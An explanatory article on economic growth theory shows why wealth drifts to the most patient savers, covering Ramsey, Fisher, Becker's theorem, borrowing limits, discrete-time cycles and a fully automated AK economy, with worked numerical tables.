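# Selection for patience: why the least impatient agent ends up owning most capital

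## What patience means in economics and how it governs saving

Selection for patience is the tendency of wealth to pass, over long periods, to the most patient people, meaning those who discount the future least. It follows from standard growth models, in which people choose how much of their income to consume or invest. In the simplest of these models, everyone earns the same wage and faces the same interest rate, yet the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, which is the machines, buildings and other durable goods that produce income. Economists described this tendency as early as 1834, but the first proof came in 1980. It is relevant to how unequal a market economy becomes, and some writers have applied the same reasoning to the values that will govern the distant future and to AI systems that might one day own property.

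An example with two people contains most of the mechanism. Ruth and Tom each earn £40,000 a year, start with £100,000 of savings and can invest at 4 per cent a year. Wages and prices stay constant, neither of them can borrow, and each plans for a family line that goes on indefinitely, so retirement and death play no part. They differ only in that Ruth discounts later well-being at 2 per cent a year and Tom at 6 per cent. If each follows the spending plan that he or she likes best, their fortunes develop roughly like this:

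| Year | Ruth's savings | Ruth's yearly spending | Tom's savings | Tom's yearly spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £100,000 | £33,000 | £100,000 | £51,300 |
| 10 | £216,000 | £36,500 | £39,000 | £46,400 |
| 20 | £344,000 | £40,300 | £5,000 | £42,000 |
| 30 | £485,000 | £44,500 | £0 | £40,000 |
| 40 | £641,000 | £49,200 | £0 | £40,000 |

Tom spends more than Ruth for the first 22 years. His savings run out in year 25, and from then on he spends exactly his wage. He could have copied Ruth's plan, but by his own weights the early years of high spending are worth more than what he gives up later, so his choice is not a mistake.

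### The four quantities

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which an agent lowers the weight it gives to later well-being. A patient agent has a low ρ. The discount factor, β = 1/(1 + ρ), is the weight the agent gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. Ruth's β is 0.980 and Tom's is 0.943. This small yearly gap compounds, so Ruth gives well-being thirty years away a little over half the weight of well-being today, while Tom gives it about a sixth.

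The rate ρ discounts well-being, which is different from discounting money. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey explained the difference in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Anyone who can freely borrow and lend at 4 per cent must be indifferent, at the margin, between £1 now and £1.04 in a year, because they can always exchange one for the other. So a patient and an impatient person with access to the same market discount money at the same rate, and we can't infer ρ directly from their choices between sums of money. Ramsey also held ρ constant over time, because otherwise later generations would overturn earlier ones' plans. If people discounted the first fifty years ahead of them more steeply than later ones, those alive in 1928 would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 at the low rate, while those alive in 2000 would weigh the same two dates at the high rate.

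The return, r, is what a unit of capital earns in a year after depreciation. A machine worth £100 that produces £12 of income and loses £8 of its value has a return of 4 per cent.

Curvature, σ, is about the percentage by which the value of an extra pound of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Doubling a person's consumption halves that value if σ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 2, as it is for Ruth and Tom. An agent with a high σ dislikes letting consumption vary over time, because an extra pound is worth much less to them in a year of high consumption than in a year of low consumption.

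### The saving rule

Suppose Ruth has found her best plan and considers moving one pound of spending from this year to next. She loses the value of a pound's consumption today. The pound grows to 1 + r pounds, each of which gives her the value of a pound's consumption next year, scaled down by β. If the gain were larger than the loss, she would move more, and if it were smaller, she would move some back, so at the best plan the two are equal. This requires the value of an extra pound to fall by about r − ρ from one year to the next. Since a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers that value by σ per cent, consumption must grow at about (r − ρ)/σ per year.

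In symbols, let u′(c) be the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption is c. The balance between this year and next is

u′(c₀) = β(1 + r) u′(c₁) = [(1 + r)/(1 + ρ)] u′(c₁).

If curvature is the same at every level of consumption, u′(c) is proportional to c^(−σ), and the condition becomes

(c₁/c₀)^σ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ).

As the interval shrinks from a year to an instant, this turns into the saving rule:

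**growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/σ.**

Ruth's consumption grows at (4 − 2)/2 = 1 per cent a year, and Tom's shrinks at the same rate. Ramsey showed that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at the proportionate rate r − ρ. Dividing that rate by σ gives the growth rate of consumption.

The rule fixes how spending changes over time and leaves its starting level open. That comes from the budget. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, write out the whole problem in continuous time. In the notation used here, a household with capital k and wage w chooses its consumption path to maximise

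∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) dt, subject to dk/dt = rk + w − c and k ≥ 0.

The last condition is the ban on borrowing, which explains why the numbers at the end of Tom's column stop changing. The rule governs his spending only while he has assets left to sell. Once he has none, he would borrow against future wages if he could, but he cannot, so he consumes his wage.

As long as the rule holds for both of them, Ruth's consumption grows relative to Tom's at (6 − 2)/2 = 2 per cent a year, whether capital earns 1 per cent or 10. Ruth gains on Tom because her ρ is lower, though whether either of them gets richer also depends on the return.

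### The threshold

With a constant wage, only a growing income from capital can pay for growing consumption. An agent therefore builds up wealth while the interest rate r exceeds its discount rate ρ, runs wealth down while r is below ρ, and keeps wealth constant when the two are equal. The curvature of utility, σ, affects how fast wealth changes but not whether it rises or falls. If Ruth's σ were 4 instead of 2, she would still save, but she would hold £278,000 after thirty years rather than £485,000.

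Ramsey argued that if people can borrow, someone whose discount rate ρ exceeds the interest rate r will spend all their capital and then borrow as much as they can, perhaps until interest payments leave them just enough to stay alive.

Whether someone is patient enough to accumulate thus depends on the interest rate. At 1 per cent Ruth would also spend down her savings, and at 7 per cent Tom would start to save. It also depends on wage growth. Suppose both wages rise by 2 per cent a year. Ruth wants her consumption to rise by only 1 per cent, so she would like to spend some of her future wages early, even though r is above her ρ. Economists using growth models usually avoid this complication by studying a steady state, in which capital, prices and everyone's consumption are constant.

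### What can pass for patience

A person without a low ρ can still save a great deal, for example out of caution. If Tom's job were insecure, he would keep a reserve even with a ρ well above the interest rate, because a year without wages or savings would be so painful. Economists call this precautionary saving. Unlike patient saving, it has a target. Once the reserve covers the losses he fears, his impatience outweighs his caution and he spends the rest, whereas Ruth keeps saving. The two kinds of saver may look alike for a few years, and their wealth diverges only over decades.

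Wealth can also make people save, or appear to make them save. In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the American economist Irving Fisher used "impatience" for a person's overall preference for income now over income later, which depended on circumstances as well as character. In an illustrative table, he gave the same farsighted, self-controlled man an impatience of 5 per cent if his income was small, rising and precarious, and 1 per cent if it was large, falling and assured. Fisher's measure therefore combines ρ with the size, timing and safety of income, which must be kept separate from ρ in the saving rule. With constant curvature, a rich and a poor household that share the same ρ and σ choose the same growth rate of consumption.

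The timing of income can make even an impatient person a lender. Fisher imagined one community that lives off nearly exhausted mines, as in Nevada, and another that has planted young orchards, as in Florida. The miners want to invest some of their income because they expect it to fall, while the planters want to borrow because they expect theirs to rise. Nevada then lends to Florida, even if Nevada has less capital and its people are no more patient. Income also falls at retirement, so in Ramsey's account a worker whose discount rate ρ equals the interest rate still saves for old age.

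The ability to plan far ahead is also distinct from ρ, which reflects how much a person cares about the future. The households in Mitra and Sorger's model all have perfect foresight. An impatient household knows every future wage and interest rate and the date its capital will run out, and it still chooses to run that capital down. In real life the two traits may well go together, but a person who can calculate the cost of a thirty-year loan to the penny may still take it, and someone who cares about the distant future as much as about today may not know how to provide for it.

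### Rae, Fisher and Ramsey

In 1834 the economist John Rae gave an early account of how capital passes to more patient people. He described an "effective desire of accumulation" and measured it by how long a person would wait for an outlay to double. Someone willing to wait fourteen years accepts a return of about 5 per cent. Rae thought that affection for others, habits of reflection and secure law and order all strengthened this desire, so his concept included foresight and safety as well as patience. Within one society, people with a weaker desire than average gradually become poor, because they sell their long-lasting assets to people with a stronger desire, who offer more than the sellers think the assets are worth. Rae also noticed that some people save only when returns are high enough. A labourer who never thought of saving in England might begin to do so in North America, where returns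 were higher.

Fisher judged that Rae had contributed more than anyone else to understanding how interest affects the distribution of wealth, and he added the loan market that Rae's account needed. People whose impatience exceeds the market rate of interest borrow from those whose impatience is below it. Each loan leaves the borrower with less in the future and the lender with less in the present, and Fisher explained that this continues until everyone's impatience at the margin equals the rate of interest. People still differ in character, though, and durable assets gradually pass to the patient. Fisher argued that fortunes would be far more equal in a nation of hermits with no loans.

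Fisher offered this as a description of real societies, where it is harder to defend. "The improvident sink like lead to the bottom," he wrote, but he added that poverty itself leaves people no margin to save, which makes it hard to tell whether impatience caused the poverty or the reverse. He also thought that luck made and destroyed fortunes much faster than thrift did, and that Henry Ford owed his wealth more to unusual investment opportunities than to saving. Heirs brought up in luxury could lose a thrifty ancestor's fortune within a few generations.

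Ramsey's paper asks how much a nation ought to save. He thought that a nation should not discount at all, and he called discounting "ethically indefensible". He let people differ in ρ only in the last pages, where he considered two cases. In the first, people care nothing for their heirs. The patient save when young and spend everything before they die, so each type holds a limited amount of capital and none takes over the whole stock. In the second, families go on for ever. Ramsey assumed that a certain finite income brings the greatest possible well-being, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some minimum. Once the economy has settled down, any family with ρ below the interest rate must be at bliss, or its consumption would still be rising, and any family with ρ above it must be at the minimum, or its consumption would still be falling. Society would therefore divide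 into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Ramsey's argument is short and holds under its assumptions. It assumes that the thrifty stop accumulating capital once they reach bliss, which allows for a whole class of them rather than a single winner. As Mitra and Sorger point out, it covers only an economy already in a steady state and leaves open whether an economy that starts elsewhere would ever reach one. Even for the steady state, there was no full proof without bliss until Robert Becker's in 1980.

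## Why the most patient household ends up with all the capital

Ruth and Tom could invest at 4 per cent however much they saved. In an economy as a whole, extra saving makes capital more plentiful and lowers its return. The return might fall far enough to stop Ruth from saving, or it might settle where both of them keep some capital. Becker (1980) showed in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* that when households differ in patience and cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital in the only possible steady state.

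### The Ramsey equilibrium

Economists call Becker's setting a Ramsey equilibrium, meaning a competitive economy in which households have different discount rates and can save but not borrow. The number of households is fixed, and each represents an endless family line. All households do the same amount of work for the same wage. One has a lower ρ than any other, and curvature may also differ between households. Firms rent capital from the households and combine it with labour to make a single good, which people can consume or install as new capital.

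Capital has diminishing returns because the number of workers is constant, so each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Because firms compete, each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, and workers receive the rest of the output. As the capital stock grows, the return on capital therefore falls and wages rise.

In equilibrium, every household follows the plan it likes best at the wages and returns it expects, and those expectations prove correct. Each year, households want to hold exactly as much capital as firms want to use. The simplest version leaves out births, taxes and public debt, although these affect the result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) shows that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can leave some capital with less patient households.

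The ban on borrowing changes the balance between this year and next that lies behind the saving rule. A household with capital can move consumption in either direction, by saving more or by selling some of what it owns. A household without capital can only save. Its best plan has to meet a weaker condition,

β(1 + r) u′(c₁) ≤ u′(c₀),

where c₀ is this year's consumption and c₁ is next year's. The two sides are equal whenever the household carries capital into next year. The left side can be smaller only for a household without savings, like Tom after year 25.

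### Why the return settles at the lowest discount rate

In a steady state, the return on capital cannot be above ρ₁, the lowest discount rate in the economy. If it were, the most patient household would keep accumulating capital forever, but capital is constant in a steady state.

Suppose instead that the return is below ρ₁, and so below everyone's discount rate. Every household would then run down its capital until it had none. As capital disappeared, the few remaining machines would become extremely productive and the return would rise sharply. So the return cannot stay below ρ₁ either.

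That leaves r = ρ₁. At this return, the most patient household keeps its capital and consumes a constant amount. All the others have a ρ above r, so their consumption would fall as long as they had capital to sell. Consumption does not fall in a steady state, so they must have no capital and live on their wages. The most patient household therefore owns the whole capital stock.

The return on capital cannot settle between the two households' discount rates. Suppose those rates are 3 and 5 per cent and the return is 4 per cent. The patient household could buy capital from the impatient one for a while, but the impatient household would eventually have none left to sell, and the patient one would still want more at that return.

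In terms of supply and demand, the long-run supply of capital is a flat line at a return of ρ₁. At a lower return nobody wants to hold capital indefinitely, at ρ₁ the most patient household will hold any amount, and at a higher return it wants ever more. Firms' demand for capital slopes downwards and meets this line at one point. The capital stock therefore depends on technology and the most patient household's discount rate. If all the other households became twice as impatient, capital, output and wages in the steady state would stay the same.

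A short calculation confirms that an impatient household does best to hold nothing. Suppose it starts without capital, earns a wage w every year and considers a plan that leaves it with savings of x₁ at the end of the first year, x₂ at the end of the second, and so on. Each pound saved returns as 1 + r pounds a year later, and the household discounts those by β. Compared with consuming the wage every year, the plan lowers its discounted well-being by at least

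u′(w) [1 − β(1 + r)] (x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …).

With ρ at 5 per cent and r at 3 per cent, the square bracket is 1 − 1.03/1.05, or about 0.019. A household that holds a pound for a year therefore loses nearly 2 per cent of the pound's value to it. Savings cannot be negative, so every plan that involves saving is worse than consuming the whole wage.

The argument is the same whether the discount rates are close together or far apart. If one household has a ρ of 3 per cent, a household with a ρ of 3.1 per cent ends up with as little capital as one with a ρ of 10 per cent. If two households share the lowest rate, together they end up with all the capital, and any division of it between them can last.

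Becker's steady state is less harsh than the one Ramsey described. The patient household has not reached bliss, and the others receive the market wage, which may be well above subsistence.

### Two households with discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent

Consider an economy with two households, one with a ρ of 3 per cent and one with a ρ of 5 per cent. When capital per head is k, output per head is k^0.3, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out every year. An extra unit of capital adds 0.3k^(−0.7) to output, so the return is

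r = 0.3k^(−0.7) − 0.05.

In the steady state r is 0.03. This gives k^0.7 = 3.75, so capital per head is about 6.61 and output per head about 1.76. Workers receive 70 per cent of output, so the wage is 1.23. The patient household owns all the capital, 13.2 for the two households, and earns 3 per cent on it, or 0.40. It consumes this income plus its wage, a total of 1.63 a year, while the impatient household consumes only its wage of 1.23.

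Wealth is as unequal as it can be, but the patient household consumes only about a third more than the other. Economies in which both households have the same ρ make a useful comparison:

| Discount rates of the two households | Return | Capital per head | Wage | Yearly consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% and 3% | 3% | 6.61 | 1.23 | 1.43 on average |
| 3% and 5% | 3% | 6.61 | 1.23 | 1.63 and 1.23 |
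| 5% and 5% | 5% | 4.80 | 1.12 | 1.36 on average |

The impatient household earns a higher wage than it would if everyone were like it, because the patient household's saving gives each worker more capital. It still consumes less, since it has no income from capital.

The gap in consumption is moderate partly because there are only two households. Whoever owns the capital, wages pay for 86 per cent of consumption in this economy and income from capital pays for 14 per cent. If there were a hundred households and only one had a ρ of 3 per cent, that household would receive the entire 14 per cent and consume about 21 a year, or 17 times as much as each of the others. Only wages prevent consumption from becoming as unequal as wealth, so the outcome is different where production no longer needs labour.

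Becker's result also assumes that each household takes the return as given, which is hard to believe of a household that owns all the capital. A sole owner might notice that each machine it adds lowers the income from all the others. In the two-household economy, an owner who took this into account would stop accumulating when the return had fallen to about 7.3 per cent, if the other household went on consuming its wage. But at that return the other household, whose ρ is 5 per cent, would also want to save. The theorem is more convincing if the most patient "household" stands for many families with the same ρ, each too small to affect the return.

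The economy may also take a long time to reach the steady state. Suppose both households start with capital of 6.61 and a σ of 2. At first the return is 3 per cent, so the patient household has no reason to buy what the impatient one wants to sell. The impatient household consumes some of its capital, so the total falls and the return rises above 3 per cent. The patient household starts to accumulate only then, and eventually brings capital per head back to 6.61.

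If the return had stayed at 3 per cent, the impatient household would have run out after about 36 years, and the rise in the return adds some years to that. With a ρ of 3.1 per cent instead of 5, it would still lose everything, but only after more than three centuries. A tiny difference in patience can therefore decide who owns the capital in the steady state but have little effect within any one lifetime.

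### What happens when people can borrow

The impatient household keeps its wage because it cannot sell that wage in advance. Bewley (1982), in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory*, studied an economy of immortal consumers with complete markets, where people can borrow against everything they will ever earn. Each household's only budget limit is then that the present value of its consumption cannot exceed its initial capital plus the present value of its future wages.

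Under this limit the saving rule always applies, because a household that has run out of capital can still borrow. If the two households have the same σ, the impatient one's consumption shrinks forever relative to the patient one's, at the rate (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/σ, where ρ₂ is the impatient household's discount rate. Total output is limited, so the impatient household's consumption falls towards zero.

With the numbers used above and a return of 3 per cent, an impatient household without capital could borrow about 41.1 against all its future wages. It would consume 1.64 in the first year, a third more than its wage, and then reduce its consumption by 1 per cent a year. After 29 years it would consume less than its wage, after a century about half of it, and after two centuries 0.22. At the outset the household prefers this plan to living on its wage, but later members of the family must work to repay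 debts they did not take on.

Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, connect Becker's result with Bewley's by letting households borrow against the next N years of wages and no more. In the steady state the return still equals ρ₁, and capital, output and the wage do not depend on N. The most patient household now owns all the capital and all the debts of the others, who have borrowed as much as they can. Each year an impatient household hands its entire wage to its creditors and lives on a new loan against the wage it will earn N years later. Its consumption is the present value of that distant wage, or

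w/(1 + ρ₁)^N.

For the economy with discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent, this gives:

| Years of wages that people can pledge | Impatient household's debt | Its yearly consumption | Patient household's yearly consumption | Impatient household's share of consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 43% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.92 | 1.95 | 32% |
| 30 | 24.2 | 0.51 | 2.36 | 18% |
| 100 | 39.0 | 0.06 | 2.80 | 2% |
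| No limit | 41.1 | 0 | 2.86 | 0% |

These figures describe steady states, in which the borrowers have long since spent what they borrowed. They leave out the earlier years when loans paid for extra consumption, so they do not show that borrowers would have been better off, by their own standards, without credit.

Becker, Borissov and Dubey see their result as support for Fisher's view that the loan market moves wealth from impatient to patient people. In practice the law limits this transfer. People can escape many debts through bankruptcy, and in most countries children do not have to repay their parents' debts beyond what they inherit. A family therefore cannot borrow against a century of wages, so the first rows of the table are more realistic than the last.

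### Convergence in continuous time

Like Ramsey's argument, Becker's theorem leaves open whether an economy that starts outside the steady state ever reaches it. An equilibrium has the turnpike property if, from some finite date on, only the most patient household owns capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that every Ramsey equilibrium has this property in the continuous-time model, where households adjust their consumption from moment to moment. The economy converges to its only steady state whatever the initial distribution of capital. The path is also efficient despite the ban on borrowing, in that no other pattern of investment could raise total consumption at one time without lowering it at another.

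The proof tracks the total capital stock. Let K* be the stock at which the return equals ρ₁. If capital is above K*, the return is below everyone's discount rate, so by the saving rule every household with capital is reducing its consumption.

Now suppose that capital stops falling while it is still above K*. At that moment wages and the return are constant, and so is the consumption of households that live on their wages. But the owners' consumption is still falling, which leaves more output for investment, so capital begins to grow. It cannot level off later, because if growth stopped, the owners' falling consumption would start it again.

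Capital would therefore keep growing, and the return would stay below every discount rate. But at such a return every household would eventually sell everything it owns, which is impossible if capital is growing. So above K* capital can only fall. It also cannot rise through K* from below, because it would then be above K* and growing.

If capital stays below K*, the return is above ρ₁ and the most patient household's consumption keeps rising. Output is limited, so this consumption must level off, which can happen only if the return approaches ρ₁. Either way, capital approaches K*. The return is then close to ρ₁ and well below the other discount rates, so the other households use up whatever capital they still have, as Tom did, and don't start saving again.

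### Cycles in discrete time

The result is weaker in discrete-time models, where households decide once per period and the capital they install in one period produces income in the next. In 1987 Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias showed that in every equilibrium of these models, each household except the most patient one runs out of capital again and again, though it may save in between.

To see why an impatient household must run out of capital, suppose it owned some in every period from some date on. Its balance between consuming now and consuming next period would then hold exactly, while the most patient household's consumption would grow at least as fast as its own balance requires. Extra consumption would therefore become more valuable to the impatient household than to the patient one, by a ratio that rises without limit. Since the patient household cannot consume more than total output,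 the impatient household's consumption would shrink towards zero. This cannot be its best plan, because it would do better to consume its wage every period.

Becker and Foias also proved that if capital settles at a constant level, that level is K* and the turnpike property holds. But capital may not settle. In the continuous-time argument, capital that was above K* and rising kept rising because its owners were consuming less. In discrete time the owners may also have less income, since more capital lowers the return on every unit they own. If the return drops sharply from one period to the next, their income falls by more than their consumption, so they have to cut investment.

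Becker, Borissov and Dubey give a production function that makes a cycle of this kind easy to calculate. Capital lasts for one period. Output is 2 + 8K when total capital K is below 1 and 9.5 + 0.5K when it is above 1, apart from some smoothing at the corner. Their own example, built along the lines of one by Becker and Foias, lets households borrow against two periods of wages, but the same technology also allows a cycle when nobody can borrow. If there are two households and the patient one has a discount factor of 0.5 per period and a σ of about 2.65, the economy can alternate for ever between these two states:

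| | Capital scarce | Capital plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total capital | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Amount that each unit of capital pays back | 8 | 0.5 |
| Patient household's income from capital | 7.5 | 0.56 |
| Wage of each household | 1 | 4.75 |
| Patient household's consumption | 7.38 | 4.38 |
| Impatient household's consumption | 1 | 4.75 |

When capital is scarce, the patient household has a high income and installs more capital for the next period. Capital then becomes plentiful and returns only half of what the household invested, so the household's income drops and it installs less. The household foresees this loss but invests anyway, because an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to it in the lean period as in the good one.

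The patient household owns all the capital throughout, so this cycle has the turnpike property even though the economy never reaches the steady state. The cycle also depends on extreme assumptions. If the patient household discounts at 3 per cent a year, each period lasts about 23 years. The impatient household has to be so impatient that it saves none of its high wage for the next period, although each unit saved would return eight units. If its σ is 1, its discount rate must be about 17 per cent a year or more. Increasing capital by a fifth also has to raise wages almost fivefold, whereas with output of k^0.3 it would raise them by less than 6 per cent.

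Becker and Foias found that such cycles cannot occur if total income from capital rises whenever the capital stock does. The economy with discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent meets this condition because income from capital is always 30 per cent of output, so that economy also converges in discrete time.

Whether other economies meet the condition depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. If capital lasts for only one period, the elasticity must be at least as large as labour's share of output, so a labour share of 0.7 requires an elasticity of at least 0.7. Durable capital makes the condition much easier to meet, because most of what an owner has after a year is the capital itself.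 With yearly periods, 5 per cent depreciation and a return of 3 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.05 is enough near the steady state. A cycle from one year to the next could therefore occur only if machines and workers were almost impossible to substitute for each other.

Where the condition fails, the turnpike property can fail too. Becker's survey of these models, *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents* (2006), reports an example by Michael Stern in which less patient households never stop owning capital for good. In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed a three-period cycle in which the most patient household itself runs out of capital again and again. Their equilibrium is also inefficient, so a different pattern of investment could have raised total consumption in some periods without lowering it in any other.

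Such reversals are possible because whether a household saves in a given period depends on more than its patience. When wages and returns swing widely, even an impatient household may save in a good period for a bad one, like Fisher's miners in Nevada. A patient household that expects high wages and poor returns may spend everything it has. These examples refute the claim that the most patient household must eventually own all the capital whatever the technology. An impatient household still cannot take its place permanently, because every less patient household has to run out of capital again and again.

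Becker, Dubey and Mitra also showed that a weaker condition guarantees the turnpike property. The largest income any single household could have, which is all capital income plus one wage, only needs to rise with the capital stock. In the cycle above, this income falls from 8.5 to 5.3 when capital becomes plentiful, so even the weaker condition fails.

Small changes in timing can also restore convergence. According to Becker, Borissov and Dubey, Kirill Borissov proved that capital converges if firms pay wages in advance, and he and Ram Sewak Dubey later showed that it also converges if households can borrow against the next period's wage. If households can borrow against two periods of wages, cycles become possible again, and the three economists did not determine which further conditions would rule them out.

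## What changes when capital no longer needs labour

Patient savers currently keep only part of what their saving produces, because extra capital lowers the return and raises wages. In the economy where output per head is k^0.3, two households that discount at 3 per cent end up with 38 per cent more capital than two that discount at 5 per cent. Yet they earn less from it, 0.20 per head a year after depreciation instead of 0.24.

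The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, the two are gross complements. Doubling capital relative to labour then more than halves a machine's earnings relative to a worker's, so capital's share of income falls. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are gross substitutes, and the same doubling raises capital's share.

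Suppose an economy produces 100, of which owners receive 30 before depreciation and workers 70. It then acquires ten times as much capital, while the number of workers and the technology stay the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 137 | 6 | 131 | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 2 | 272 | 156 | 115 | 58% |

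When owners hold ten times as much capital, workers gain in every case. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, owners earn a fifth of what they did before. If it is 2, they earn five times as much.

### Evidence on substitution

Most estimates for existing economies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests labour is the scarcer input.

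The French economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He argued that saving by the rich has long increased inequality and will continue to do so, which requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes. His evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, but capital's share of income was not higher then. Trammell and Patel reply that heavy regulation of capital in those decades or shifts in what people bought could explain this.

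Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, further objected that owners live on what remains after depreciation, which falls proportionally faster than the gross return. If a machine earns 8 per cent and loses 5 per cent of its value each year, a drop in the gross return from 8 to 7 per cent cuts the net return by a third, from 3 to 2. Rognlie found that, after this adjustment, the standard estimates are well below the elasticity Piketty needed.

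Recent American data are mixed. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* classed the rise in capital's share of income as strong evidence of an economic transformation, but found no decisive evidence across its twelve indicators. One indicator measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up with owners of capital throughout the supply chain. That share would reach 100 per cent if machines could reproduce themselves without workers, but it has been flat or slightly falling. The rise in capital's overall share may also have other causes, such as higher monopoly profits.

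All these figures describe machines that need people to run them. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but we can't infer much from them about machines that could do every job.

### An economy without labour

Suppose that machines can do all work, including building and repairing other machines. Each unit of capital then produces the same amount however many units there are, because no shortage of workers holds production back. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula

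Y = AK,

where Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. If a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the return is r = A − δ. It stays constant as capital accumulates, whereas in Becker's economy it falls to the lowest discount rate.

Owners now have no wage, so they live on their capital alone. An owner with capital k and consumption c accumulates according to

dk/dt = rk − c.

The saving rule makes consumption grow at (r − ρ)/σ. On the owner's best plan, capital grows at the same rate, so the owner spends a constant fraction of it every year:

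c = [r − (r − ρ)/σ] k.

With logarithmic utility (σ = 1), this simplifies to c = ρk. An owner with a ρ of 1 per cent spends 1 per cent of the fortune each year, and one with a ρ of 3 per cent spends 3 per cent. Their fortunes grow at r − 0.01 and r − 0.03, so the ratio of the first to the second grows at 2 per cent a year whatever the return.

Ruth and Tom both have a σ of 2. Without wages, and at a return of 20 per cent, her fortune would grow by 9 per cent a year and his by 7. Tom would never run out of capital, and he would become richer than he ever was as a wage earner. But his share of total wealth would shrink towards zero, and so would his share of consumption, because he would have no wage to support it.

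### How long it takes

The arithmetic is simplest with the ratio of an owner's wealth to everyone else's. Suppose that all the others have the same, higher discount rate and that everyone has logarithmic utility. An owner with 1 per cent of wealth has 1/99 of what the others have. To own half, this ratio must rise to 1, a 99-fold increase. With a one-point gap in discount rates it grows at 1 per cent a year, so the time needed is

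ln(99)/0.01 ≈ 460 years.

To own 99 per cent, the owner must increase the ratio another 99-fold, which takes another 460 years.

| Starting share of wealth | Gap in discount rates | Years to own half | Years to own 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 1 point | 460 | 920 |
| 1% | 3 points | 150 | 310 |
| One millionth | 1 point | 1,380 | 1,840 |
| One millionth | 3 points | 460 | 610 |

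Faster growth does not shorten these times, because a higher return increases all fortunes by the same factor. The return could be very high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its capital in about a year.

Even at a return of 20 per cent, the economy would change far more quickly than its ownership. If the patient owner discounts at 1 per cent and the others at 2, output grows more than 60-million-fold in the first century, while the patient owner's share of wealth rises from 1 to 2.7 per cent. Growth at that pace would probably run into shortages of land, energy or materials long before the patient owner held most of the wealth. The shift in ownership would continue after growth ended, because owners with logarithmic utility and no wages spend a fraction of their wealth equal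 to their discount rate ρ, whatever returns they expect. The ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the others' therefore keeps growing at the same rate.

### When the most patient owner loses

So far, owners have differed only in ρ. Suppose that Anna has a ρ of 1 per cent and a σ of 2, while Ben has a ρ of 4 per cent and a σ of 1. The growth of their fortunes depends on the return:

| Return | Anna's fortune grows at | Ben's fortune grows at |
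| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 7% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 16% |

Anna cares more about the future than Ben does, but at a return of 20 per cent she expects to be much richer later. Because of her high σ, an extra pound will then be worth very little to her, so she spends 10.5 per cent of her fortune each year, while Ben spends only 4 per cent. This gap of 6.5 points is much larger than the gap in their discount rates. If Ben started with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, he would own half after about 70 years.

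The winner can be found by rearranging the saving rule. Let g be the growth rate of the economy. An owner's fortune grows faster than the economy if (r − ρ)/σ is greater than g, or in other words if

ρ + σg < r.

The left side is the return at which an owner would choose to let consumption grow at exactly g. The person with the lowest ρ + σg needs the lowest return to keep up with the economy, and in the long run owns nearly everything. Without growth, this sum is just ρ, as in Becker's steady state. At 2 per cent growth, Anna's sum is 5 per cent and Ben's is 6, so she ends up with nearly all the capital. Above 3 per cent growth, Ben does. Rapid growth therefore favours people whose desire for more consumption fades slowly, even if they are less patient.

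Nakamura (2014) showed in *On Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology* that, in an AK economy, even the most impatient household can come to own almost all the capital if its σ is low enough. It never owns all of it, because the other households may also grow richer, even as their share shrinks.

People may also value owning capital for its own sake, in addition to the return it earns, and so may save when someone who cares only about consumption would not. Tsukahara (2016), in *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, added this motive to Nakamura's model and found that the most impatient household could end up with all the capital if capital is not very productive.

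### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel agree with Piketty's critics about the past but think his conclusion will become true once machines can do all work. Wages will then make up a negligible share of income, and almost everyone's income will depend on what they own. The Gini coefficient ranges from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is above 0.9, because the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of them and the poorer half own only 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might rise to 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

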